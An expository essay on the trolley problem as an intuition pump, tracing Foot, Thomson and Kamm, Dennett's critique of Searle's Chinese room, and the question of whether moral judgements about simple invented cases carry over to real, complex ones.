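# The trolley problem as an intuition pump, and what its simple framing leaves out

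## Where trolley cases came from and what they were for

A trolley case is a short invented story in which someone can save several people only by doing something that kills one. In Switch, the best-known case, a runaway trolley (the American word for a tram) is heading towards five people on a track. A bystander can throw a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In Footbridge, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Most people think it is acceptable to throw the switch but not to push the man, although each act kills one person and saves five. The trolley problem is the puzzle of why killing one person to save five seems permissible in some cases and wrong in others.

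The puzzle bears on an old dispute in moral philosophy. According to consequentialism, whether an act is right depends only on how good its results are, so if five survivors are better than one, an agent should do whatever leaves five alive. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, can be wrong even when they would bring about the better result. The trolley literature often uses the broader word "nonconsequentialist" for anyone who rejects consequentialism. Consequentialists have to explain away the strong feeling that pushing is wrong in Footbridge, while deontologists have to explain why the ban on killing does not apply in Switch when it applies elsewhere.

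This is also why the stories are so artificial. Frances Kamm, in *Who Turned the Trolley?* (2013), compares them to scientific experiments: a philosopher builds a case in which two principles yield opposite verdicts, asks which seems right, and keeps or revises the principles accordingly. Daniel Dennett calls a story that draws out a judgement in this way an intuition pump.

In 1905, Frank Chapman Sharp gave undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin an early version of the trolley problem in which the person on the side track was the switchman's own child. The German legal scholars Karl Engisch and Hans Welzel discussed similar dilemmas in 1930 and 1951, respectively.

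### Foot's essay on abortion

The modern debate began with Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), in which the tram is one example among many. The essay came out in the *Oxford Review* in the year that abortion became legal in the United Kingdom, as David Edmonds notes in *Thought experiment 10* (2025). Foot thought people were mixing up two questions about abortion: whether a fetus has the rights of a child, and what anyone may do when helping one human being means harming another. She used parallel stories about adults, whose rights nobody doubts, to examine the second question without first settling the status of the fetus.

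Philippa Foot's subject was the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic writers used to separate permissible operations from forbidden ones. The doctrine distinguishes what people intend, as an end or as a means, from what they merely foresee. It holds that an agent may sometimes knowingly cause, as a side effect, a harm that the agent may not intend. On this view, a surgeon may perform a hysterectomy on a pregnant woman even though the fetus will die, because the death is a side effect. The surgeon may not crush a child's skull during labour, even if the mother will otherwise die, because that counts as intending the child's death. Many non-Catholics thought this was sophistry, since the child dies in both operations.

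Foot gave the doctrine of double effect a fair hearing. She pointed out that it does not permit every harm that one foresees but does not intend. Merchants who knowingly sell poisonous cooking oil are murderers, even though the deaths are no part of their plan. But she also found a weakness in the doctrine. Some effects are so close to what an agent aims at that they must count as part of the aim, and nobody had a good account of how close they had to be. Suppose a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and the explorers trapped behind him have a stick of dynamite as floodwater rises. If they blew him up, they could hardly plead that they meant only to blow him into small pieces and merely foresaw that he would die.

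Foot introduces the tram as evidence for the doctrine of double effect. She first describes a judge facing rioters who hold five hostages and demand a culprit for a crime. He does not know who committed it, and can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot compares the judge with a pilot choosing where to crash his plane, then replaces the pilot with the driver of a runaway tram to make the parallel closer. The driver can only steer from one narrow track, where five men are working, to another, where there is one. Both the judge and the driver can save five people by an act that kills one. Yet we say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one, while the judge's plan appals most of us. Double effect explains the contrast, because the judge needs his victim dead and the driver does not. Foot observes that if the man on the track found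 a foothold and survived, the driver would not jump down and brain him with a crowbar.

Other pairs of cases in the essay have the same structure. Doctors will give a scarce drug to five patients who each need a fifth of the supply rather than to one who needs all of it, but they may not kill a man to make a life-saving serum from his body. Someone who can rescue either five men or one from torture should rescue the five, but if a tyrant threatens to torture five men unless we torture one, we may refuse. If we had to comply, any villain could make murder our duty by threatening something worse.

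Foot had once found these arguments for double effect conclusive, but by 1967 she preferred an explanation in terms of negative and positive duties. A negative duty is a duty not to harm people, for instance by killing or robbing them. A positive duty is a duty to help them, and Foot stretched the term to cover acts of charity. Negative duties are in general stricter. Parents may not commit murder to get food for their starving children, even though the duty to feed one's children is about as strict as a duty to help can be. The tram driver has a negative duty to each of the six men and cannot fulfil all six duties, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge has only a positive duty to rescue the hostages, and he would have to break a negative duty to do it. The doctors can allocate the scarce drug by weighing one duty to help against another, but using the serum would mean killing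 someone to help others.

The two theories agree about every case so far. To distinguish them, Foot added a hospital where doctors can save five patients by making a gas, but the process releases lethal fumes into the room of another patient whom they cannot move. His death would be only a side effect, like the death of the patient who goes without the scarce drug, so double effect gives no reason to treat the two cases differently. Making the gas still seems wrong, and the strictness of the duty not to kill explains why.

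Foot then returned to operations that kill a child to save its mother, and applied her principle to them. If both will die unless the doctor kills the child, she thought it reasonable to operate by any method. She objected that the rule against ever intending an innocent death forbids the operation even then. If the child would survive its mother's death, she thought the Catholic prohibition might be correct, but only if the fetus has the moral status of a child, and then because of the duty not to kill rather than because of anyone's intention.

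Foot did not claim to have found a complete theory. She denied having shown that nobody may ever injure one person to help others, whatever the balance of good and evil, and she apologised for the levity of her examples. In *The Trolley Problem*, a Cambridge University Press essay collection, Hallvard Lillehammer calls the result a series of imperfect but illuminating analogies. Her friend Elizabeth Anscombe disputed even one of the easy cases. In a reply printed directly after the essay in the *Oxford Review*, Anscombe argued that a doctor who gives one patient the whole dose of the scarce drug wrongs nobody, because none of the other five can say the doctor owed it to him, and the drug was not wasted. Anscombe accepted that helping more people is a good reason to act, but thought that a person who acts for some other reason does not necessarily act badly.

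### Thomson's bystander

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson turned the tram case into a problem in its own right. Foot had never directly compared the tram driver with the doctor who kills someone for their organs, as James Mahon points out in *Murderer At The Switch* (2021). Thomson did in her 1976 paper *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem*, where she asked why the driver may turn his trolley when a surgeon may not cut up one healthy person to save five patients who need organs. Philosophers call the surgeon's case Transplant.

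Thomson then changed who decides where the trolley goes. In her 1976 paper, the driver dies of shock and a passenger has to decide. In *The Trolley Problem* (1985), she gave the decision to a bystander next to the switch, which became the standard version of Switch. The change matters because a driver who fails to steer kills five people, whereas a bystander who leaves the switch alone lets them die. The bystander therefore faces the surgeon's choice between killing one and letting five die, and on Foot's account he should not turn the trolley. Thomson thought he may turn it. If she was right, the difference between killing and letting die cannot be what makes the surgeon's act wrong.

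She also tested the distinction with a case in which the surgeon's five patients need organs because he poisoned them, hoping to inherit their money, and he now repents. He will have killed five people if he does nothing, but only one if he operates on the healthy visitor. He still may not operate, so the plausible thought that killing five is worse than killing one is not enough to determine what an agent may do.

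Perhaps the surgeon's fault is that he uses someone. Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat a person merely as a means, and Thomson considered testing for this by asking whether the agent could still save the five if the one person vanished just before the agent acted. The surgeon could save nobody without the healthy visitor, so he was using him, but the bystander could still save the five by turning the trolley, so he was not using the workman on the side track.

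Thomson's counterexample was Loop. In this version, the side track curves back to the main line, so a trolley sent along it would reach the five from the other direction if the one man on the loop were not heavy enough to stop it. Turning the trolley saves the five only because he is there, so the bystander needs him just as the surgeon needs his visitor. Thomson acknowledged that some people feel more uneasy about Loop than about Switch, but she could not believe that an extra piece of track makes a major moral difference.

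A single simple rule would have to fit all of these cases. For each case, the table lists Thomson's 1985 verdict on whether the agent may act, alongside the verdicts that three candidate rules imply.

| Case | Thomson in 1985 | Save the greater number | Do not kill one rather than let five die | Do not kill one as a means to saving five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tram driver | Yes | Yes | Yes (he kills either way) | Yes |
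| Switch | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Loop | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Footbridge | No | Yes | No | No |
| Transplant | No | Yes | No | No |
| Hospital gas | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Every rule gets at least two cases wrong, but each counterexample is only as strong as the verdict it relies on. A strict consequentialist can reply that the surgeon ought to operate if nothing else is at stake, and a defender of double effect can say that turning the trolley in Loop is wrong. The first reply is hard to accept. The second is easier to accept because people waver on Loop, but the defender of double effect still has to deal with the hospital gas case.

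Thomson's own proposal in 1985 set two conditions, both of which the bystander meets. He saves the five by making something that already threatens them threaten one person instead, and the steps he takes to do so do not in themselves violate anyone's rights. The agents in Transplant and in the hospital case fail the first condition. The surgeon, for example, does not redirect the five patients' organ failure towards his visitor. Footbridge meets the first condition, because the trolley that threatened five comes to threaten one, but it fails the second. Shoving someone off a bridge violates his rights even if he lands unhurt, whereas turning a trolley onto a side track would not wrong the workman if by some miracle it missed him.

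Thomson had to repair her account almost at once. In one variant, the agent only has to wobble a handrail on which the man is leaning, and wobbling a handrail violates nobody's rights. She answered that the means include everything the agent must succeed in doing for the plan to work, including toppling the man. In another variant, the bystander has to borrow the workman's nail file to work the switch. She conceded, a little reluctantly, that he probably may do so, and concluded that only violations of stringent rights count. She found opinion divided on a third variant, in which a mayor has invited hospital patients to picnic on a disused track and guaranteed that no trolley will ever come down it. He now stands at the switch, with five workmen on the main line and one patient on the disused track. Thomson thought it plain that he may not break his promise, and was surprised that some people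 thought he may.

She also admitted that it was unclear to her why morality should make an exception only for redirecting threats. Her main evidence for the exception was that it fitted her intuitions about the cases, but a principle designed to fit a set of intuitions can hardly provide independent support for them. Mahon asks why it should matter to the workman on the side track that nobody infringed his right not to be shoved, if the bystander infringed his right not to be killed.

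### The reversal

In 2008 Thomson withdrew the verdict on which her version of the problem depended. *Turning the Trolley* describes how a graduate student, Alex Friedman, went through the published solutions, including hers, and showed that none of them worked. Friedman concluded that there was nothing to solve, because the bystander is not permitted to turn the trolley, and Thomson came to agree.

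Thomson's main argument adds a third track. The bystander can turn the trolley right, killing one workman, or left, killing himself, or he can do nothing and let the five die. Thomson argued that if he could save the five by sacrificing himself, he may not sacrifice the workman instead. Morality does not require him to give up his own life either, so if he is unwilling to die, he should let the five die. Removing the third track brings back Switch. The bystander can no longer sacrifice himself, but he knows that he would not do so if he could, and Thomson thought he could not decently force a stranger to make a sacrifice that he would refuse to make himself.

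Thomson had another argument for the rare bystander who would gladly die for the five. The workman on the track has no obligation to give up his life and has not agreed to, and nobody else may make that choice for him. The driver in Foot's story, by contrast, must steer away because otherwise he will kill five people unjustly. This brought Thomson back to Foot's view that negative duties outweigh positive ones, though she said she knew of no fully convincing account of why they do. It also left unexplained why so many people find it obvious that the bystander may turn the trolley.

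Kamm devoted much of the first of her 2013 Tanner Lectures, at Berkeley, to a reply to Thomson. She objected first that imposing a sacrifice on someone is different from demanding that he volunteer for it. A government may sometimes conscript soldiers who had no duty to enlist. A person may put a shield around the five, knowing that the trolley will bounce off and hit someone else, even if she would not do it when the trolley would bounce towards her. And a swimmer who would not give up her own life preserver to save five people may still throw a spare one to the five rather than to a single person who also needs it. Thomson would say that killing is different, since the swimmer only lets the one die. Kamm answered that something other than Thomson's principle must then explain the difference. The principle that we may not impose sacrifices we would not make ourselves would, on its own, rule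 out the swimmer's choice too.

A related objection is that an act can be indecent without being wrong. In *Character and the Trolley*, Robert Shaver imagines someone who would not accept even a blackened toenail to save five lives. He is in no position to feel entitled to impose sacrifices on others, but it does not follow that whatever he does to save the five is forbidden.

Kamm's most damaging objection concerns the driver, whom both Foot and Thomson had treated as the easy case. Suppose the driver cannot steer, and can stop the trolley only by pressing a button that tips a heavy man off a bridge in front of it. He kills five if he does nothing and one if he presses the button. Foot's reasoning, and Thomson's in 2008, implies that he should press it, yet doing so seems as bad as pushing the man by hand. It appears that even someone who would otherwise kill five may not kill one in just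 any way. The distinction between killing and letting die cannot explain that limit, because the driver kills someone either way. The objection does not rely on the disputed verdict about the bystander, so Thomson's change of mind about that case does not answer it. She could reply that the driver may press the button, but most people would find that very hard to believe.

Kamm acknowledged that not everything supported her view, and she offered Thomson a better argument than any in the 2008 paper. A trolley is about to kill eight people. A bystander can turn it left, where it will kill one person, or right, where it will block his only way to reach and save five others. Kamm thought he should turn it right, letting five die rather than killing one. She then had to explain why he may kill one rather than let five die in Switch. She tentatively answered that people in the path of a trolley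 have a complaint about what is happening to them, while people who merely lose help that a stranger was free to withhold do not.

In her view the trolley problem survives the reversal as the question of why, even when the alternative is only to let others die, an agent may sometimes kill in some ways but not in others. Philosophers still disagree about what the bystander may or must do. In Lillehammer's collection, William FitzPatrick argues that Thomson should have kept her original view, and he bases the permission to turn the trolley on reasonable norms for sharing the risk of death in public spaces. Helen Frowe has argued that the bystander must turn it, because people have a duty to prevent harm when they can do so without violating anyone's rights or bearing an unreasonable burden. Peter Graham rejects that premise and holds that the bystander may leave the switch alone.

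## How an intuition pump works

Philosophers who disagree about what the bystander may do all argue by changing one detail of the story and asking whether the verdict changes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett examined this method in the philosophy of mind, where he thought a famous story had misled many readers. He explained how such a story produces a judgement and how to find out which part of the story is responsible.

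### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a room and following written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. In the scenario, people outside take his answers for those of a native speaker. He does everything that a computer running the same program would do, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program, however good, is never enough for understanding.

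Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" in *The Milk of Human Intentionality* (1980), his reply to Searle. He wrote that Searle had built a device for provoking intuitions by producing variations on a basic thought experiment. Dennett thought such a device was usually "a persuader or pedagogical tool" for bringing people round to what its author already believes, and seldom a means of discovery. He said he loved using intuition pumps himself, but he objected that Searle relied almost entirely on "ill-gotten gains", meaning intuitions that readers had only because Searle presented the case misleadingly.

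Dennett's later remarks were warmer, though not quite consistent. In *Elbow Room* (1984), a book on free will, he explained that philosophers design intuition pumps to focus readers on "the important" features of a problem and keep them from getting bogged down in detail. The quotation marks are his, and they matter because the story's author decides what is important. He saw nothing wrong with this in principle, but thought people often abused the technique, though seldom deliberately. In John Brockman's *Intuition Pumps* (1996), Dennett recalled that he had first used the term in a "derogatory" way. Then, in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), he denied ever meaning it to be disparaging. The 1980 reply gives some support to both recollections, since Dennett wrote favorably of intuition pumps in general but attacked Searle's.

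On Dennett's account, an intuition pump highlights a few features of a situation and leaves the rest vague. Readers attend to those features and intuitively reach a judgement, often a forceful one. They take it for a judgement about the whole situation, although a turn of phrase or an omission may have produced it. They cannot tell where the judgement came from by how certain they feel.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter suggested examining an intuition pump by treating the story as a machine with many settings and turning all the knobs. In their commentary on John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, published in *The Mind's I* (1981), Hofstadter and Dennett listed five knobs for stories about simulated minds: what the simulation is made of, how finely it copies a brain, how big it is, who or what carries out the steps, and how fast. Searle had chosen paper and symbols, a coarse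 level of detail, a room, a human being and a very slow pace. With these settings, readers naturally identify with the man in the room, who is their size and speaks their language, and hardly think about the system he is part of.

Another philosopher, John Haugeland, had tried different settings. He imagined a woman whose neurons can no longer signal one another, and a tiny, extremely fast demon who runs around her brain stimulating each neuron at the right moment. Searle agreed that this woman still understands what she says, because her neurons have the right causal powers and only need some help. Hofstadter and Dennett pointed out that Searle now considered the woman and ignored the demon, whereas in the Chinese room he had considered only the man doing the work. They then enlarged the woman's brain to the size of the Earth, slowed the demon down until he was an ordinary man working at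 a normal pace, and asked whether Searle would now side with the woman or the demon.

Even a single phrase can be a knob. Searle had mocked the idea that a person who knows no Chinese might understand it in conjunction with "bits of paper". In a letter to The New York Review of Books in June 1982, Dennett proposed replacing the bits of paper with "the Library of Congress with its attendant staff", which he thought closer to the size of the program the story needs. A system that large no longer sounds much like one man. Searle replied that size made no difference, because even a system as big as the Library of Congress cannot attach meanings to the symbols.

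Dennett had given readers a reason to distrust their first reaction to Searle's Chinese room, but he still had to answer Searle's claim about symbols and meaning separately. He accepted a similar limit in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, where he varied a story about free will. He claimed that the original story was untrustworthy because its details interfered so much with readers' judgement, but not that his variations proved people responsible for what they do.

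### Turning the knobs on Switch

Switch takes about three sentences to tell and leaves most of its stipulations unstated. Each stipulation rules out a question that someone beside a real track might ask.

| Stipulation | A question it rules out |
|---|---|
| Two options | Could the bystander shout a warning or derail the trolley? |
| Certain outcomes | Might the man on the side track jump clear? |
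| Interchangeable victims | Is one of them a child, or the bystander's brother? |
| A lone agent | Is a signaller already dealing with it? |
| No past | Why are these people on the tracks, and did anyone promise them safety? |
| No later effects | What will happen when other people hear about it? |
| No time to look for alternatives | Could the bystander telephone the depot first? |

Sharp varied one of these details in 1905 when he put the switchman's own child on the side track. The numbers stay the same, but the switchman now has a duty to one of the six that he does not have to the others. Someone who thinks a stranger should turn the trolley can consistently think a father need not. The usual verdict on Switch therefore depends on the bystander having no ties to anyone involved, a condition seldom stated in the story.

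Giving the people on the tracks a past has a similar effect. Thomson did this by having a mayor promise the picnickers that no trolley would come. If instead the five had climbed a fence with a warning sign on it, while the one man was eating his lunch where the railway had told him he would be safe, many readers would hesitate to turn the trolley, because the five took a risk that he did not. In Foot's version all six were men at work on the line, so readers could assume that they had accepted much the same danger. When a retelling mentions only "people", readers have to guess whether that is true.

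Adding a second agent raises the question of whose decision it is. If a trained signaller is also at the switch, the bystander has to consider whether to leave the decision to her, and if both throw the switch, they may undo each other's work. When the bystander is alone at the switch, what should happen and what the bystander should do are the same question.

The stipulation about later effects matters most in Transplant. If surgeons killed healthy visitors for their organs, people would soon stay away from hospitals, and more than five might die as a result. A consequentialist can therefore condemn the surgeon without accepting any special rule against killing. Philosophers who want to block this reply add that nobody will ever find out. But readers may be unable to set aside what they know about hospitals, and their horror at the surgeon may come partly from effects that the author has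 ruled out. The stipulation matters less in Switch, since few people would change how they live on learning that bystanders sometimes divert trolleys. So part of the contrast between readers' reactions to the two cases could come from how well they follow the stipulation.

Two other stipulations, the lack of time and the lack of alternatives, work together. If the bystander had ten minutes, hardly anyone would advise him to wait by the switch instead of running down the track, shouting, or ringing the depot. Even people who approve of turning the trolley approve of it only as a last resort, and the story rules out every other option from the start. It also stipulates that the outcome is certain. If the man on the side track might jump clear, the bystander would be imposing a risk of death rather than a death, and would have to ask how large a risk he may impose.

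Footbridge changes several features of Switch at once. The agent pushes the victim by hand instead of using a switch, the victim is standing on a bridge instead of on a track, and the plan now needs the victim's body. Philosophers have built further cases to separate these changes. Kamm's case of the driver with a button removes the shove but still uses the victim's body. Loop also uses the victim's body, but it keeps the switch.

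In Footbridge, readers also have to believe that a man's body will stop a trolley and that the person pushing him can know this, which is much harder to believe than anything in Switch. Everyone knows that railway switches divert trains. A reader who secretly doubts that the push would work has a good reason to refuse that is unrelated to the distinction between means and side effects.

Dennett distrusted an intuition that changes when someone alters a detail that looks irrelevant. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, likens this to a computer science technique called smoothed analysis, which disregards an input that makes a program run slowly if the slightest change to that input removes the problem. Trolley philosophers, by contrast, build pairs of cases in the hope that the verdict will change, and treat the change as their finding. The two approaches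 are compatible as long as people can agree beforehand on which details are irrelevant, but often they cannot. Thomson considers the extra track in Loop trivial, while a defender of double effect considers it decisive. Varying the case can show that readers react to the track, but it takes moral argument to decide whether they should.

### Why philosophers want artificial cases

A story can strongly influence its readers, but Kamm's *Morality, Mortality* (1993) gave the best reason for studying invented cases instead of real decisions. She argued that real cases rarely contain only the factors under study. Anyone who wants to know how two factors weigh against each other should therefore look at a case containing only those two, even if it has to be artificial.

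Suppose an official closes a floodgate to save a crowded district, which drowns a man in a house on the other side. People who argue about whether she was right may disagree about killing and letting die, but they may also disagree about whether the man had ignored an order to leave, whether she had the legal authority, how likely the district was to flood, or whether she should have acted an hour earlier. Nobody can repeat the flood with only one of these things changed. In Switch, a philosopher can change one detail at a time and stipulate all the facts, so that any remaining disagreement is about morality. It also helps that readers have no personal stake in an invented case. Foot used stories about adults in an essay on abortion for much the same reason.

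Kamm's argument is convincing but limited. If two cases differ in only one respect and people judge them differently, that respect is the obvious place to look for an explanation. But the same factor might not count in the same way at a real floodgate, which is a question of what the philosopher James Wilson calls external validity.

Dennett was less tolerant of artificial cases, at least the wilder ones. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* recounts that he had no patience with stories about cows that give birth to sharks or demons that freeze water by smiling at it. When such stories were defended on the grounds that Galileo had also ignored friction, he answered that, as a rule of thumb, a thought experiment is less useful the further it departs from reality. Trolley cases do fairly well by this standard, since trams can run away, switches can divert them, and nothing in Switch breaks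 a law of nature. Switch departs furthest from reality in how much the bystander knows.

A more general worry is what an intuition is evidence of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* observes that few people object to imaginary scenarios as illustrations, but that using them to investigate reality is controversial. Paul Thagard, in *Thought Experiments Considered Harmful* (2014), accepts that thought experiments can suggest hypotheses and expose flaws in existing theories. He objects to treating the resulting intuitions as evidence, because he thinks evidence should be reliable, repeatable, robust and causally connected with the world. This objection is more serious for Kamm's method than for Dennett's, because she uses verdicts about cases to test principles. Her defenders can reply that no instrument measures wrongness, and that a moral theory that ignored all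 judgements about cases would have very little to start from.

Philosophers can use intuitions without simply trusting them. Williams and Barwich (2025), in *Science as Intuition Pump*, read Dennett as denying that intuitions have any special authority but still using them as a starting point, which philosophers should then revise in the light of science. Their examples are consciousness and free will, where there is a good deal of relevant science. It is less clear what could guide such revision in ethics, but moral philosophers do revise their intuitions, as Thomson did with hers about Switch.

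### What readers have to accept

James Wilson, a philosopher at University College London, treats thought experiments as a kind of storytelling with its own conventions, for example in a 2020 essay for the magazine *Aeon*. Readers have to accept these conventions before their answers count. Students new to Switch often break the conventions, and their teachers correct them.

One convention is an all-knowing narrator. When the narrator of Switch says that the trolley will kill the five, it will, and a student who doubts this has misunderstood the exercise. Novels have such narrators too, but their characters usually know much less than the narrator, while the bystander in Switch has to act on exactly what the narrator knows. People at a real railway line have only partial knowledge, and working out how to act on it is a large part of what makes such decisions hard.

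The narrator also limits the options. The bystander can only turn the trolley or leave it, and a student who suggests shouting or throwing a bag on the line is told that it wouldn't work. This is fair, because a third option would let everyone avoid the choice the author wants to study. Outside the story, though, looking for a third option is often the most useful thing a person can do, and someone who considered only the first two might deserve blame.

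Readers must also trust that the author has named everything relevant. If the story mentions no promise, there was none, and if it mentions no one's age, age does not matter. This convention matters a great deal because deciding what is relevant already takes moral judgement. An author who leaves out how the six people came to be on the tracks has assumed that their past makes no difference to what the bystander may do. Thomson's mayor is good evidence that it can, since the permission she then saw in Switch held only if the bystander had made no promise like the mayor's.

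No author can include every detail in such a story, so readers fill the gaps, often without noticing. One may picture railway workers who know the risks of the job, and another may picture hikers who have wandered onto the line. If these two readers disagree about the switch, they may be applying different principles, or they may be applying the same principle to the different cases they have imagined, and readers can't tell which from the story. This uncertainty weakens what Wilson calls internal validity, which is how well a case is designed to test its intended point.

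An author might try to fix this by adding detail, but Wilson finds a tension between using a case as an experiment and using it to appeal to the imagination. An experiment should contain as little as possible, so that nothing interferes with the factor under study, while readers need enough detail to feel that they are judging a situation and not solving a puzzle. If the man on the side track has a name and a daughter who expects him home for supper, readers can picture what it would mean to kill him. But they may then want to spare him for her sake, which has nothing to do with the difference between killing and letting die. If he remains "one person", they can compare five with one and answer without imagining a death.

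## When a judgement about a simple case carries over to a complex one

Even if every reader of Switch pictured the same six workmen and agreed that the bystander may turn the trolley, their agreement would not settle whether a health minister may adopt a plan that saves five patients but results in another patient's death. To apply their judgement to the minister, they would have to assume that whatever matters in Switch matters in the same way in other cases. Moral philosophers often make this assumption without stating it, and a famous argument about euthanasia depends on it.

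### Smith and Jones

Many doctors believe they may withhold treatment from a dying patient but may not give a lethal injection. The American philosopher James Rachels attacked this rule in 1975, in *Active and passive euthanasia*. He described a patient in unbearable pain who asks his doctor to end his life. Under the rule, the doctor may stop treatment so that the patient dies sooner, but may not kill him. Rachels thought people accept the rule because they believe killing is worse than letting die, and he tried to show that this belief is false.

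Rachels invented two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns the child in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water before Jones can touch him. Jones watches, ready to push the child's head back under, but never needs to. The cases differ only in that Smith kills the child and Jones lets him die. Hardly anyone thinks Jones behaved better. Rachels concluded that the bare difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance, so it cannot justify the rule about euthanasia either.

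The first part of this argument resembles a controlled experiment, in that Rachels changes one factor, sees no change in the verdict, and infers that the factor makes no difference to this pair. He then extends the conclusion from two greedy cousins to all cases of killing and letting die, including those in hospitals. This step is valid only if a factor that matters in any pair of cases matters in every pair. In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot stressed how sweeping the conclusion is, writing that Rachels and others deny that the distinction "ever plays a part in determining the moral character of an action".

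Thomson's 1976 paper, which gave the trolley problem its name, opens with an argument of the same kind. Alfred kills his wife by putting cleaning fluid in her coffee. Bert watches his wife put it in her own coffee by mistake and withholds the antidote. Thomson agreed that Bert is no better than Alfred, but she thought the comparison was a bad argument against the view that killing is worse than letting die, because people who hold that view need not mean that killing is worse in every pair of otherwise similar acts.

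Two of her other cases show why. In one, a president learns that a nuclear missile is heading for New York and can deflect it only onto the smaller city of Worcester. In the other, a president can save New York only by launching one of his own missiles at Worcester. Both must choose between killing the people of Worcester and letting the people of New York die, yet deflecting the missile seems permissible and launching one does not. The course handout *Thomson, Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (2022) reports her conclusion that killing is probably worse than letting die, but that nobody can apply this thesis to a new case without asking what threatens whom and what claims each person has.

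### Factors that add and factors that multiply

In *The additive fallacy*, the philosopher Shelly Kagan (1988) called arguments like the one about Smith and Jones contrast arguments. He argued that they go wrong by assuming that the moral status of an act is a sum, to which each factor contributes a fixed amount regardless of the rest of the case. If so, removing a factor changes the total by the same amount in every case, and a single pair of cases is enough to measure that factor's contribution. Kagan objected that factors may combine in other ways.

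Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Letting someone die scores 1 and killing scores 3. The victim's claim to protection scores 10 for an innocent stranger and 0 for someone who is trying to murder the agent. A higher total means a worse act.

| How the scores combine | Victim | Letting die | Killing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | Innocent stranger | 11 | 13 | 2 |
| Adding | Attacker | 1 | 3 | 2 |
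| Multiplying | Innocent stranger | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Multiplying | Attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the scores add, the difference between killing and letting die is the same in every pair of cases. If they multiply, killing is three times as bad as letting die whenever the victim has some claim to protection, but the difference disappears when the victim has none. Multiplication fits what most people think about self-defence. Someone may push an attacker into a pit if he will otherwise kill her, and if he falls in by himself, she may refuse to throw him a rope that would let him resume the attack. A philosopher who studied only such cases would find no difference between killing and letting die, and might wrongly conclude that there never is one.

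The case of Smith and Jones needs another explanation, since a child in a bath has as strong a claim to protection as anyone. Perhaps their motives are so vile that readers can't see any further difference between the two men. Or perhaps readers are comparing the men's characters, which are the same, more than their actions. The doctor in the euthanasia case has no such motive, so readers might still see a difference between killing and letting die there, even if they miss it with Smith and Jones. Kagan's objection does not prove that they would. Rachels's conclusion could still be right, but he would need a separate argument about doctors to support it.

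Contrast arguments are no safer when made by people who think killing is worse than letting die. If killing is worse in Transplant, it does not follow that it is worse for a hospital patient who is begging to die. Still, one pair of cases in which a factor makes a difference is enough to refute the claim that it never does, while one pair in which it makes no difference cannot establish that claim.

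Kamm uses the term "principle of contextual interaction" for the idea that a factor may have different effects in different settings. She accepts the principle but still relies on comparing invented cases. It helps explain why she needs so many of them, since each variant tests the factor in another setting. It also limits what she can conclude, because the setting that matters in practice may be one she has not tried.

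A factor may even have opposite effects in different cases. In *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Campbell Brown (2020) discusses a view, which Graham Oddie based on Kant, that happiness makes things better if the happy person is virtuous and worse if that person is vicious. On the simplest theory of how values add, v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y), where v(X) is the value of X being true. Happiness must then contribute the same amount whether the person is virtuous or vicious, so the Kantian view is impossible on this theory.

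Brown points out that this theory was never credible. If Y is the same statement as X, then "X and Y" means no more than X, so the formula implies that v(X) = 2v(X), which is true only if v(X) is zero. Since X could be any statement, nothing would have any value. The formula counts some things twice. For example, "she is virtuous" and "she is happy" each contain the weaker statement that she is virtuous or happy, so adding their values includes the value of that statement twice.

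Brown's corrected formula is v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(if X then Y), in which the last term covers only what Y adds to X. Happiness contributes through the statement "if she is virtuous, she is happy" for a virtuous person, and through "if she is not virtuous, she is happy" for a vicious one. These statements can have different values, so the formula no longer rules out the Kantian view. Brown therefore suggests calling the mistake in contrast arguments the "Naive Additive Fallacy", since addition is harmless when done properly.

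With the correction, addition still works, but this doesn't help Rachels, who needs a factor to contribute the same amount in every case. Other defences of addition have the same drawback. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, argues that one can always find how good a thing is by adding up how good its features are, if one picks the right features. Perhaps deserved happiness is what is good, and the vicious person's happiness is undeserved. Similarly, perhaps what is bad is killing someone who has a claim not to be killed, and the woman defending herself does not do that. But then a philosopher must know the right description of a factor before building a pair of cases to test it, and the pair was supposed to help find that description. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, argues that the familiar picture of weighing reasons on a scale can accommodate weights that change with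 context.

### Two ways a sound judgement can fail elsewhere

Social scientists face a similar problem with experiments, which they call external validity. Dowding (2022), in *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory*, illustrates it with an imaginary study in which people read a candidate's election address next to a photograph. Changing only the candidate's hair colour slightly changes how many people would vote for the candidate. Even if the study is faultless, we may learn nothing from it about real elections, because hair colour might matter only when voters have just one other piece of information. Real voters usually have many.

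James Wilson applies the same test to thought experiments in ethics. He argues that a correct judgement about an invented case can fail to hold in a real one for two reasons. The moral factors may interact differently, as Kagan warned, or the causal structure may differ, so that an act which saves five people in the story has some other effect in the world. A philosopher might detect the first problem by thinking harder about morality, but detecting the second requires finding out how the real situation works.

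Wilson's concern about causes has a well-known parallel in education, which Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, and Jeremy Hardie discuss in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012). In the 1980s Tennessee randomly assigned young children to small or ordinary classes, and those in small classes learned more. California began cutting class sizes across the state in 1996, with disappointing results. The state suddenly needed thousands of extra teachers and hired many who lacked full qualifications, and schools had to take space from other activities for classrooms. Tennessee's experiment had been small enough to avoid shortages of qualified teachers and space.

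The Tennessee result was sound. Small classes helped there, where schools also had enough good teachers and rooms. Whether they would help in California depended on whether it had enough of both too, and the size of the reform made both scarcer. Repeating the original experiment, however carefully, would not have revealed this problem.

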